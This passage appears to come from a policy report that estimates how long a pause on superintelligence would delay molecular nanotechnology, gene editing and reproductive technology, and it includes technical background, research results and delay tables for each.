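Nanotechnology includes both simple products, such as stain-resistant trousers, and an imagined desktop factory that would build goods molecule by molecule. A pause would hardly affect the simple products, but it could delay the factory by years, because human engineers might need most of a century to build one, or might never manage it. On a central estimate, a 10-year pause would delay the factory by about seven years and a 50-year pause by about 36, though the longer delay could be anywhere from zero to 50 years.

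### Trousers, proteins and factories

Nanomaterials are substances whose useful properties come from structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, such as the coatings that make fabric shed stains. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. Chemists make nanomaterials in bulk, without choosing where each atom goes. Companies already sell them, and ordinary research would keep improving them during a pause. The New Atlantis argued in 2004 that American lawmakers who backed nanotechnology had something much grander in mind than stain-resistant "nano-pants".

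Biological nanotechnology uses molecules that assemble themselves in water. In DNA origami, researchers mix one long strand of DNA with about two hundred short ones, which bind to chosen places on the long strand and pull it into a planned shape. One small test tube yields hundreds of billions of copies at once. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, mentions spheres, cubes and flasks built this way, and a DNA device that targeted tumours in mice.

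Proteins are harder to design but can do more chemistry. Cells build them with ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids in the order a gene specifies. A ribosome can add up to about twenty amino acids a second and makes an error every few thousand. People can now use AI to design proteins that never existed in nature. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and in 2025 his group at the University of Washington reported newly designed enzymes that split a common type of chemical bond. Many natural enzymes still work faster. The AI models used for this are narrow, so much of the work might continue even under a strict pause.

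Molecular manufacturing means building products by using programmed machinery to position atoms or molecules. So far, nobody can do this with more than a few atoms at a time. It is the only one of these technologies that a pause might delay by decades.

### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the technical case for molecular manufacturing in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed factories full of microscopic conveyor belts, gears and arms, built from stiff materials such as diamond. A tool at the end of an arm would carry a reactive fragment of a molecule, press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece until a bond formed, then pull away. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. The position of the arm determines which molecules meet, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random and the chemist relies on some being more likely to react than others.

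Heat makes this difficult, because it keeps every atom jiggling. Drexler treats the arm as a spring, whose tip strays from its intended position by a typical distance of

σ = √(k_B × T / stiffness)

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose the fragment bonds in the wrong place if the tip strays by 0.1 nanometres in one particular direction. That would happen about once in two million attempts. With an arm twice as stiff, it would happen about once in 500 billion. Small gains in stiffness therefore remove nearly all the errors from heat, which is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond.

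Drexler estimated that one arm could perform about a million operations a second, and that a complete factory could copy itself in under three hours. Forethought argues that small machines in general should reproduce quickly, because they have more surface for their weight and so can take in material faster. At Drexler's rate, one gram of factory would become a million tonnes in less than five days, given enough energy, raw material and cooling.

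### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never work. He said a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the ones that react, so a machine would need many fingers to control them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that had bonded to one could not be released at will. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, he replied in an open letter in April 2003 that no technical proposal had ever called for such fingers.

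*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented their last exchange, in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water, and that living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He thought that without enzymes, pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said their machinery would hold reactive molecules apart and bring together only the intended ones, preventing most unwanted reactions.

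Neither man had an experiment that could settle the question. In 2006, *A Matter of Size*, a review by the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what speeds, error rates or efficiency such factories might reach, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding experimental demonstrations to test the theory. Such demonstrations have started to appear only in the past few years.

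### Atoms placed one at a time

Researchers move single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip just above a surface and maps the atoms by measuring a tiny electric current. In 1990 IBM scientists used one to spell the company's initials in xenon atoms. But xenon barely sticks to a surface, and a solid product needs strong chemical bonds. Other researchers later used electrons from the tip to knock hydrogen atoms off silicon, and built transistors around single atoms at the exposed spots.

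The first attempt to deposit carbon on diamond failed. In the 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which wanted to build a desktop factory fed with simple gases such as propane. According to titotal, almost everyone involved worked on theory. The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface is extremely hard to image, and a team needs images to tell whether it has placed an atom there.

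Freitas and Merkle also co-authored the best results so far, which come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that works on silicon. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) explain its method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The method swaps the roles of the microscope's tip and the surface. The usual sharp tip has an unknown arrangement of atoms at its end, so CBN instead uses a blunt silicon probe with a flat, clean top and scatters tall molecules over the surface beneath it. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing tip that images the probe, and CBN builds on the probe itself.

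The same molecules serve as tools. To place carbon, an operator strips off the iodine atom that caps a molecule, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms. The operator lines the pair up with the target, turns the voltage off, and repeatedly brings the two surfaces together and apart, moving 0.05 nanometres closer each time. The microscope takes a new image after each approach. When an image shows a reaction, the operator moves to a fresh molecule, checks the result and carries on.

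In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms wherever they wanted carbon to go. Their largest pattern was an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. They also added a second pair to one already in place, which produced a chain of four carbon atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, where the same tool was much less reliable and often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving carbon.

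| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend its neighbour too | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

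These results rebut part of Smalley's argument. A tool with no enzyme and no extra fingers, moved straight in and out, produced the intended reaction on prepared silicon more than nine times in ten. The tool was not too sticky to release the carbon, because the carbon's bond to the tool usually broke before its bond to the silicon. But the results cover only a few reactions on a single crystal, at 77 kelvin (about −196 °C) or lower. They also come from preprints by a company that has filed patents on the method and does not publish the underlying data.

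### From eighteen atoms to a factory

The four carbon transfers in the table, done in sequence, build two chains side by side. If each transfer succeeds or fails independently, the whole sequence works about 70% of the time. A part with a million carbon atoms would take 500,000 transfers. To have an even chance of building it without a mistake, the machine could make at most one error in about 720,000 transfers. All 163 silicon removals succeeded, but that shows only that the error rate for that operation is probably below about 2%.

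Machines could tolerate more errors if they could correct them. Blue and colleagues took a small step towards this when they noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it with another tool. But inspection takes time, and the process is already slow. If one transfer takes an hour, which is only a guess, a single microscope would need about three million billion years to build a milligram of carbon. Drexler's imagined arm would be 3.6 billion times as fast, but building a milligram in an hour would still take seven billion of them.

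The work could go much faster before anyone builds such an arm. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI-controlled system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules. Software like this could run many microscopes day and night. But each of CBN's tools delivers its carbon only once, so a factory would also need a way to reload them. Nobody has yet used mechanosynthesis to make a moving part, let alone an arm that could make another arm.

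### Could a superintelligence do it in a few years?

Yudkowsky has described a much faster route, which a reader quotes in a comment on titotal's essay. In his scenario, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order. The proteins it gets back form something like a ribosome controlled by sound. It uses this to build better machines, which then build diamond-like ones. Cotra's guess of a year or two requires a route about as fast as this, and Epoch AI thinks nobody can yet check that guess.

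Parts of this are plausible. AlphaFold has since solved much of the problem of predicting how natural proteins fold. Ribosomes show that one molecular machine can build others, and laboratories can produce a new protein within weeks. The field has also been tiny, with one experimental team in the Nanofactory Collaboration and a single company behind the recent results. Progress may have been slow mainly because so few people worked on it. If so, millions of capable AI researchers would make a large difference.

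The weak point is the step from soft proteins in water to stiff machines in a vacuum. titotal asks why a wobbly protein would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled probe does, and how it would stop two tools from sticking together. In simulations of one proposed design, tools stuck together when they met. Yudkowsky does not answer either question in his outline. A superintelligence might, but it would probably need many experiments.

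Better simulation could replace some of those experiments. Exact quantum calculations are possible only for the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations. With the standard approximation, simulating ten times as many atoms can take about a thousand times as much computing. Accurate runs can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A reader of titotal's essay replied that an AI could easily wait that long, and that machine learning might provide approximations that need much less computing. That is a fair reply about computing time, but the approximations also have to be accurate enough.

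CBN's results contain evidence for both sides. Whether its tool leaves carbon behind depends on which of two bonds breaks first. Blue and colleagues calculated the bonds' strengths as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, a difference of less than 1%, and could not predict the outcome with confidence. They needed the microscope to find out that the tool succeeded 93% of the time on one surface and 54% on the other. But they reasoned that replacing the tool's germanium atom with a carbon atom would hold the carbon pair more tightly, and the new tool pulled out a silicon atom every time. That idea made an unreliable operation dependable, and a superintelligence should have many more like it.

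Even so, some experiments would have to be done one after another. Suppose that designing, making and testing a protein takes two weeks, and that the same cycle for a new microscope tool takes two months. A route with 75 rounds of each would take about 15 years, even if the AI's reasoning took no time. If robots cut each microscope round to a week, the whole route would take a little over four years. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many rounds the real route would need. Finishing within two years would require either very few rounds or simulations good enough to replace most of them.

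The first steps towards molecular manufacturing now have funding, although critics sometimes say that nobody has a funded path to it. In *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the Government of Canada promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project by CBN, whose sister company prints banknotes and wanted fraud-proof security features. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, described this as a five-year project to commercialise the technology. Seven years later, CBN has published patterns of up to 18 atoms, but no published plan with a budget leads from these first steps to a factory.

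A larger sum has gone into a technology that only sounds similar. The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* reports on a Californian start-up whose "Matter Compiler" builds tiny machines directly from code. The machines' smallest features are a few thousandths of a millimetre across, or thousands of atoms wide, so the compiler does not place single atoms.

### The delay to a first factory

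This section counts nanotechnology as achieved when a factory can make most of its own parts by mechanosynthesis. Proponents have forecast this far too early. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to help fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned commercial factories by 2030.

titotal guessed in 2023 that molecular manufacturing would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happened at all. This deliberately leaves out any sudden leap in AI, so it is an estimate of the human-pace date and says little about what a superintelligence could do. It also predates CBN's results. titotal wrote that placing even one carbon pair had proved too hard, and within three years CBN had placed nine in a pattern, although on silicon and not on diamond. That is a reason to expect the factory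 somewhat sooner, but most of the difficult steps are still to come.

At human pace, a reasonable central date for nanotechnology is 2086 (H = 60), with an early case of 2056 (H = 30). In the central case, 56 years of work at human pace remain in 2030. If 80% of that work is compressible and superintelligence does that part ten times as fast, f is 0.28 and the remaining work takes about 16 years, close to the longer of the two experimental schedules above. The table also shows the delays, in years, if superintelligence needs only 3 years or as many as 28.

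| Assumption | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans finish in 2056; superintelligence needs 7 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 18.7 |
| Humans finish in 2086; superintelligence needs 16 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 36.0 |
| Humans finish in 2086; superintelligence needs 3 years | 1.9 | 9.5 | 47.3 |
| Humans finish in 2086; superintelligence needs 28 years | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Humans could never build it, but superintelligence could | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
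| Nobody could ever build it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nanotechnology would be delayed much longer than fusion because so much of the work is research, and because humans would still have decades of work left when a 10-year pause ended. In the central case, they would be six years short of a factory even after a 50-year pause.

The estimate is also far less certain than the one for fusion, where researchers know which machine they are trying to build and roughly how long such machines take. Nobody knows whether molecular manufacturing can work at all, and the last two rows of the table depend entirely on that. If there is a 30% chance that nobody could build a useful factory, a 20% chance that only a superintelligence could, and a 50% chance of the central case, the average delay is 1.1 years for the 2-year pause, 5.6 for the 10-year pause and 28 for the 50-year pause. Quite different probabilities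 are also defensible, and they would change the average for the 50-year pause by many years.

A delay to the first molecular factory would also delay nearly everything made with it. Fusion could take thirty years after its first plant to supply a tenth of the world's electricity, but if Drexler is even roughly right, molecular factories could multiply within weeks. Regulation and product design would then take longer than manufacturing.

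Work during the pause could shorten the delay considerably. If expert-level AI doubled the pace, a 10-year pause would delay the factory by 4.4 years in the central case, and a 50-year pause by about 12. If a strict treaty limited large chemistry simulations, it might instead slow researchers by a tenth, which would lengthen the delays to 7.5 and 37 years. Extra money could matter as much as AI, since the field is so small. CBN's project was meant to cost C$220 million, and a government could pay for ten like it, unless it chose not to because it feared what such factories might build.

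## How long would gene editing be delayed?

Gene editing means changing the DNA of living cells at a chosen place. Doctors already treat patients with it, so a pause would hardly affect the treatments closest to use. A 10-year pause would delay treatments for inherited diseases of the blood and liver by about a year and a half. It would delay editing the many genes that contribute to heart disease or diabetes, in adults or in embryos, by about seven years, because most of that research has yet to be done.

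### Cutting, converting and rewriting DNA

DNA is a long sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, paired across two strands. To find one place in it, scientists make a short piece of RNA, called a guide, that matches about twenty letters of the target. The guide leads a bacterial protein, usually Cas9, to the matching site. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) explains that what happens there depends on the method.

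CRISPR's Cas9 enzyme cuts both strands of the DNA. The cell rejoins the ends but often adds or loses a few letters, which usually disables the gene. That helps when the gene is harmful. To correct a gene, scientists can supply a template for the cell to copy, but cells do this too unreliably for most treatments.

Base editing joins a weakened Cas9, which cannot cut both DNA strands, to an enzyme that chemically converts one DNA letter into another. One kind of base editor turns a C–G pair into T–A, and another turns A–T into G–C. The enzyme sometimes converts neighbouring letters too.

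In prime editing, Cas9 cuts only one strand of the DNA. The guide is longer and contains the new sequence, which an attached enzyme copies into the DNA. The method can replace any letter with any other and insert or delete short stretches. Li and colleagues consider base editing the more mature and efficient choice for most single-letter faults.

With any of these methods, the guide may also match a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome. An unintended change there is called an off-target edit, and in some genes it could cause cancer.

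### Single-gene diseases in patients

In late 2023, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle cell disease. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them in a laboratory, clear the bone marrow with chemotherapy and put the edited cells back. Superinteressante's *Bebê com doença incurável recebe primeira terapia pessoal de edição de genes* gives the price in England as £1,651,000.

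Liver treatments are simpler because doctors can infuse the editor into the blood inside tiny fatty particles, which liver cells readily absorb. Often only some of the cells need correcting. *Application of CRISPR-Cas9-Based Gene Editing Technology in Inherited Liver Diseases* describes mice with inherited iron overload in which editing about 11% of the liver's DNA significantly reduced the iron.

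The most advanced treatment of this kind is lonvo-z, from the American company Intellia Therapeutics. It disables a liver gene in people with hereditary angioedema, a disease that causes dangerous attacks of swelling in about one person in 50,000. BioSpace's *Intellia heads to FDA after notching first late-stage win* reports that in a trial with 80 patients, those given lonvo-z had 87% fewer attacks than those on placebo. Over six months, 62% of patients given lonvo-z had no attacks, compared with 11% on placebo. Intellia hopes to start selling it in the first half of 2027.

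Each of these medicines makes the same edit in every patient. Thousands of people have mutations so rare that no company would develop a drug for them. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia made a drug for one baby, KJ Muldoon. His liver could not make CPS1, an enzyme that helps clear ammonia from the blood. About half of babies with severe CPS1 deficiency die in early infancy. The team designed a base editor for his mutation, tested it in cells, mice and monkeys, and gave him the first dose about seven months after his diagnosis, according to *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took only a week to approve the request to treat him.

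KJ can now eat more protein and needs less medicine, but "this treatment isn't a cure", one of his doctors says in *Children’s Hospital of Philadelphia Marks One-Year Anniversary* (2026). Topol points out in *The First Human to Undergo In Vivo CRISPR 2.0 Personalized Genome Editing* that no one has measured how many of KJ's liver cells carry the correction, because a biopsy would have been risky. The cost of the treatment is also unknown, since most of the companies involved worked for free.

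Trials to repeat the approach are only beginning. BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* reports that a team at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California planned to start one by the end of 2026, at the University of California, San Francisco, for a child with a rare immune disease. Faults in any of six genes can cause the disease, so the team wants to test several editors under one application. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, helped launch Aurora Therapeutics in January 2026 to make such treatments repeatedly. Another company, EveryONE Medicines, closed in March. An anonymous source blamed the FDA's new rules, which still required a separate application for each drug.

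Those rules are in a draft document, the FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), which describes how developers could prove that individualised treatments work. In October the FDA went further and proposed an approval framework for treatments that help different groups of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*). If regulators adopt it, a developer might no longer have to start again for every mutation.

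Gene editors are harder to deliver to organs other than the liver. Viruses can carry them into more tissues, but the immune system may attack the viruses, and large editors barely fit inside. Researchers have corrected an inherited lung and liver disease in mice using fatty particles that reach both organs. The brain is much harder to reach, and no approved treatment edits genes there.

### Years of trials, weeks of waiting

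After laboratory and animal tests, a new medicine normally goes through three phases of trials in people. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated the average time drugs spent in each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Average length | What has to wait for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 2.3 years | Doctors watch each small group before raising the dose |
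| Phase 2: first evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | Researchers follow patients to see whether they improve |
| Phase 3: comparison with placebo or the usual treatment | 3.3 years | Enough patients must fall ill, recover or stay well to show a difference |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Nothing |

The total is 10.5 years. Lonvo-z has moved about twice as fast. Its first infusions were in late 2021 (Medical Xpress, 2024), so approval in early 2027 would come about five and a half years later. *CRISPR-Based Therapy for Hereditary Angioedema* (2024) reported the phase 2 results in October 2024, and the main phase 3 results followed in April 2026.

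Only part of that time was spent waiting to see what the drug did. In phase 3, doctors counted each patient's attacks from week 5 to week 28, according to the trial abstract in *Lonvoguran Ziclumeran* (Ivancevich, 2026). The rest was spent finding patients, making the drug, analysing results and preparing for the next phase. A superintelligence could shorten some of that, though finding 80 people with a rare disease would still take time.

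Angioedema treatments can be tested quickly because untreated patients have frequent attacks. A trial of an edit meant to prevent heart attacks would need thousands of volunteers and several years, unless regulators accepted lower cholesterol as enough evidence. Some harms also appear only after a long time or in large groups of patients. In October 2025 the FDA stopped two phase 3 trials of nex-z, another Intellia treatment, after a patient developed severe liver problems. The patient died days later. Intellia's chief executive said the patient had other illnesses, and the FDA has since let the trials resume. The FDA also recommends monitoring patients for up to 15 years after gene editing, although most of that can happen after approval.

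### Many genes in one patient

The risk of common diseases such as diabetes usually depends on thousands of genetic variants rather than one faulty gene. Each variant is a place where people's DNA differs, and it raises or lowers the risk slightly. In a computer simulation of treatments that neutralised such variants, *Future Preventive Gene Therapy of Polygenic Diseases from a Population Genetics Perspective* (Oliynyk, 2019) found that diseases of early and middle age would become less common in proportion to the risk removed.

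Nobody has tried this in patients. The closest attempts are early trials of treatments that disable PCSK9 or ANGPTL3, two liver genes that raise blood fats, but each treatment edits only one gene. The risk would grow with each added edit. If each had a 1% chance of causing a harmful off-target change, to use an invented figure, ten edits would have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one, and forty would have a 33% chance. This is why an error rate that doctors might accept for a dying baby would be far too high for a healthy adult.

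Some edits would also come too late. If a variant affects how the brain develops before birth, editing it in an adult may do nothing. Heart disease is a better target, because cholesterol damages arteries over decades and the liver largely controls cholesterol levels.

### Embryo editing and the law

An edit made just after fertilisation can reach every cell, including those of the brain, and the child can pass it on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and he went to prison for three years. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 70 countries have laws against using edited embryos to have children. In the United States, Congress bars the FDA from considering such experiments. Many countries allow research on donated embryos, usually for up to 14 days.

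Two teams have recently tried base editing on such embryos. Kathy Niakan's group at Cambridge disabled a gene to learn what it does in early development. Dietrich Egli's group at Columbia changed genes that affect cholesterol and the oxygen-carrying protein in blood. Older studies found that CRISPR cutting could make an embryo lose an entire chromosome, and base editing caused far less damage of that kind. Both teams still found off-target edits, and some of their embryos were mosaics, meaning that only some cells had the intended change. Egli called the work the bottom of "a long stairway". The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticized news coverage of his study, which came out before peer review, for making the method seem safer than the evidence supports.

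Companies are nevertheless preparing to use it. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. Her staff take stem cells from donated embryos with inherited diseases and test which gene-editing tools correct the genetic fault safely, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban. Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic testing of embryos, also wants to bring editing into clinics, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*.

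Few families need embryo editing to avoid single-gene diseases, because parents can usually test several IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* considers this safer and cheaper than editing. But testing doesn't always work. NPR interviewed a couple who want to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF gave them one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. They have donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in the company.

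A superintelligence could help prevent mosaics and off-target edits, but showing that an edited child grows up healthy would still require waiting for the child to grow up. As the ethicist Laurie Zoloth told Hunt, nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child.

### What ten edits might do

The case for embryo editing is much stronger if it can prevent common diseases, which choosing among a few embryos can do only to a limited extent. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large the benefit might be.

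They give each person a liability to a disease, a score that combines all genetic and other influences. Scores follow a bell curve, and people above a certain threshold get the disease. If 10% of people develop type 2 diabetes, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Replacing the risky version of a variant with the protective one lowers a person's score, on average, by:

reduction = 2 × p × b

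Here p is the share of gene copies in the population that are the risky version, and b is how much each risky copy adds to the score. The 2 is there because everyone has two copies of the gene. Subtracting the reductions for all the edits from the old average gives the new average, and the new risk is the share of people still above the threshold. For diabetes, the predicted result of ten edits corresponds to a total reduction of about 1.6 standard deviations. This puts the threshold 2.88 standard deviations above the new average, and 0.2% of people exceed it.

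| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Editing would reduce the risk of diabetes and heart disease so steeply because rare variants protect against them. Almost everyone carries two copies of the riskier variant, so almost everyone would benefit from the edit. A single edit has only a small advantage over existing methods. Changing the best-known Alzheimer's variant would cut the risk of the disease from 5% to 2.9%, while choosing embryos without the variant would cut it to 3.2%.

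These are upper limits, because Visscher and colleagues assumed that every variant linked to a disease causes it. Often the real cause is a nearby variant that people tend to inherit along with the linked one. If the two most important heart disease variants turned out not to cause the disease, the predicted reduction in risk would shrink from about 32-fold to under 10-fold. A 32-fold reduction gives a risk of 0.19%, slightly higher than the 0.1% in the paper's main results. The same variant can also protect against one disease and promote another, and nobody knows what many rare protective variants would do in combination.

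Critics objected to both the science and the ethics. A reply in *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), argued that the risk is considerable and the benefits uncertain. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Briefly Noted* attacked the paper under the heading "Eugenics in Nature". Visscher and colleagues accept many of the scientific objections and calculate that editing would widen inequalities in health until more than half the population had it. Their model is useful for showing how much could be gained if biologists found the right variants, but it is weak evidence that anyone could safely edit ten of them.

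### AI-designed editors and variant predictions

AI has already designed a working gene editor. The Californian company Profluent trained a model on natural CRISPR proteins and in 2024 released one of its designs, OpenCRISPR-1. The protein differs from the usual Cas9 by about 400 amino acids. Profluent found that OpenCRISPR-1 edited its targets in human cells about as well as Cas9, with 95% fewer off-target edits. Origin is also testing editors that AI helped to design.

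Other models predict the effects of genetic variants. Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense (2023) covers all 71 million possible single-letter DNA changes that swap one amino acid for another in a human protein. It classified 89% of them as probably harmful or probably harmless, while human experts had confirmed the effects of only 0.1%. Most variants behind common diseases lie outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins. AlphaGenome, a later DeepMind model, predicts how these variants change gene activity, and it matched or beat the best earlier models in 24 of 26 tests.

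Such predictions narrow the search, but researchers still need health records and DNA from millions of people to confirm which variants cause disease. Better design also doesn't speed up the trials. Even if AI had designed lonvo-z in an afternoon, patients would still have waited most of the time from 2021 to 2027. Even KJ's doctors, Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas, needed six months to finish checking his own DNA for off-target edits.

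A strict treaty could also hamper the modelling. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, distinguishes harmful from harmless variants of a breast cancer gene with over 90% accuracy. Training it took roughly 2×10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in the two draft treaties, so a larger successor would need a medical exception.

### The delay to each goal

Superintelligence could speed up much less of the work in trials than in research. Suppose it does 80% of research work and 20% of trial work ten times as fast as humans, and the rest no faster. Each year of research that humans do during a pause then adds 0.72 years to the delay, and each year of trials adds 0.18. The table assumes that research comes first.

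| Goal | Human-pace date | Research + trials left in 2030 | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat most single-gene diseases of blood and liver | 2035 | 1 + 4 years | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Treat single-gene diseases of other organs | 2045 | 7 + 8 years | 1.4 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Edit about ten genes in patients | 2055 | 15 + 10 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| Correct one gene in embryos | 2045 | 5 + 10 years | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
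| Edit about ten genes in embryos | 2070 | 25 + 15 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 20.7 |

The dates are judgements, though the last one starts from a published estimate. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of disease variants might become technically possible in about 30 years, around 2055, and Nature's *We need to talk about human genome editing* (2025) also predicts the technology within "a few decades". The table adds 15 years to 2055 for animal studies, the first pregnancies and several years of monitoring the children. Editing ten genes in patients has an earlier date because researchers could start with well-understood liver genes.

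A pause would delay gene editing treatments for blood and liver diseases the least, because humans are already delivering them. Casgevy is already in use, so a pause cannot delay it, and lonvo-z should reach patients before 2030. By then, most of the remaining work on these diseases would be trials, which a superintelligence could shorten only a little.

That last assumption may be too pessimistic, since much of lonvo-z's five and a half years was spent on recruitment and preparation. If half of trial time could be compressed, the longest delay would rise from 1.4 years to 2.5 for blood and liver treatments, and from 20.7 years to 24.8 for ten edits in embryos. If Amodei's tenfold speed-up for biology applied to trials as well as research, a 10-year pause would delay ten-gene treatment for patients by 9 years, and a 50-year pause would delay it by 22.5 years.

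AI permitted during the pause could shorten the delay by more than these changes lengthen it. If expert-level AI doubled the pace of research but did not speed up trials, a 10-year pause would delay ten-gene treatment by 3.8 years instead of 7.2, and a 50-year pause would delay it by 5.1 years instead of 12.6. A strict treaty that slowed research by a fifth would increase the delay from a 10-year pause from 7.2 years to 7.8.

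The embryo figures also depend on governments lifting their bans. A pause causes no delay where a ban would stay in force regardless of the evidence, so a 50% chance of permanent bans would halve the expected figures. Even without a pause, ten-gene embryo editing would not arrive until around 2049. By then adults might be able to have the same edits cheaply and safely, and Visscher and colleagues suggest this could be better because people could decide for themselves. In that case, a delay to embryo editing would matter much less than a delay to treatments for patients.

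## How long would reproductive technology be delayed, and could it make a pause more useful?

A 10-year pause would delay laboratory-made eggs by about six years and a complete artificial womb by about seven, but it would hardly affect embryo selection. Parents who cannot have an embryo edited can already choose among several embryos, and companies sell predictions of each one's height and IQ. Laboratory-made eggs would give parents far more embryos to choose from, and an artificial womb might one day replace pregnancy.

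Some supporters of a pause want to use reproductive technology during it to raise people intelligent enough to handle superintelligence safely, which could take fifty years or more.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo at a time to the womb. Before the transfer, technicians can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA to calculate a polygenic score. This score adds up the effects of thousands of genetic variants, weighted by how strongly each is associated with a trait in large studies of adults. Live Science (2026) names Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that offer this. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Herasight screens for health risks as well as height, longevity and IQ.

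The average gain from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos is:

gain = m × r × s

Here m is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve, r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and s is the standard deviation of the trait among siblings. For ten embryos, m is 1.54. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, but only about half of the variance is among siblings, so s is 15/√2, or 10.6 points. One of the strongest current scores correlates at about 0.45 with general mental ability among siblings, by its developers' estimate. The gain is then 1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6, or 7.3 IQ points.

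That assumes the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Many embryos fail to implant or are miscarried, and the parents then use the next one on the list. The last column of the table assumes that half of all embryos fail, roughly the rate at a good clinic, and that at least one succeeds.

| Embryos | Gain if none fails (IQ points) | Gain if half fail (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
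| 10 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

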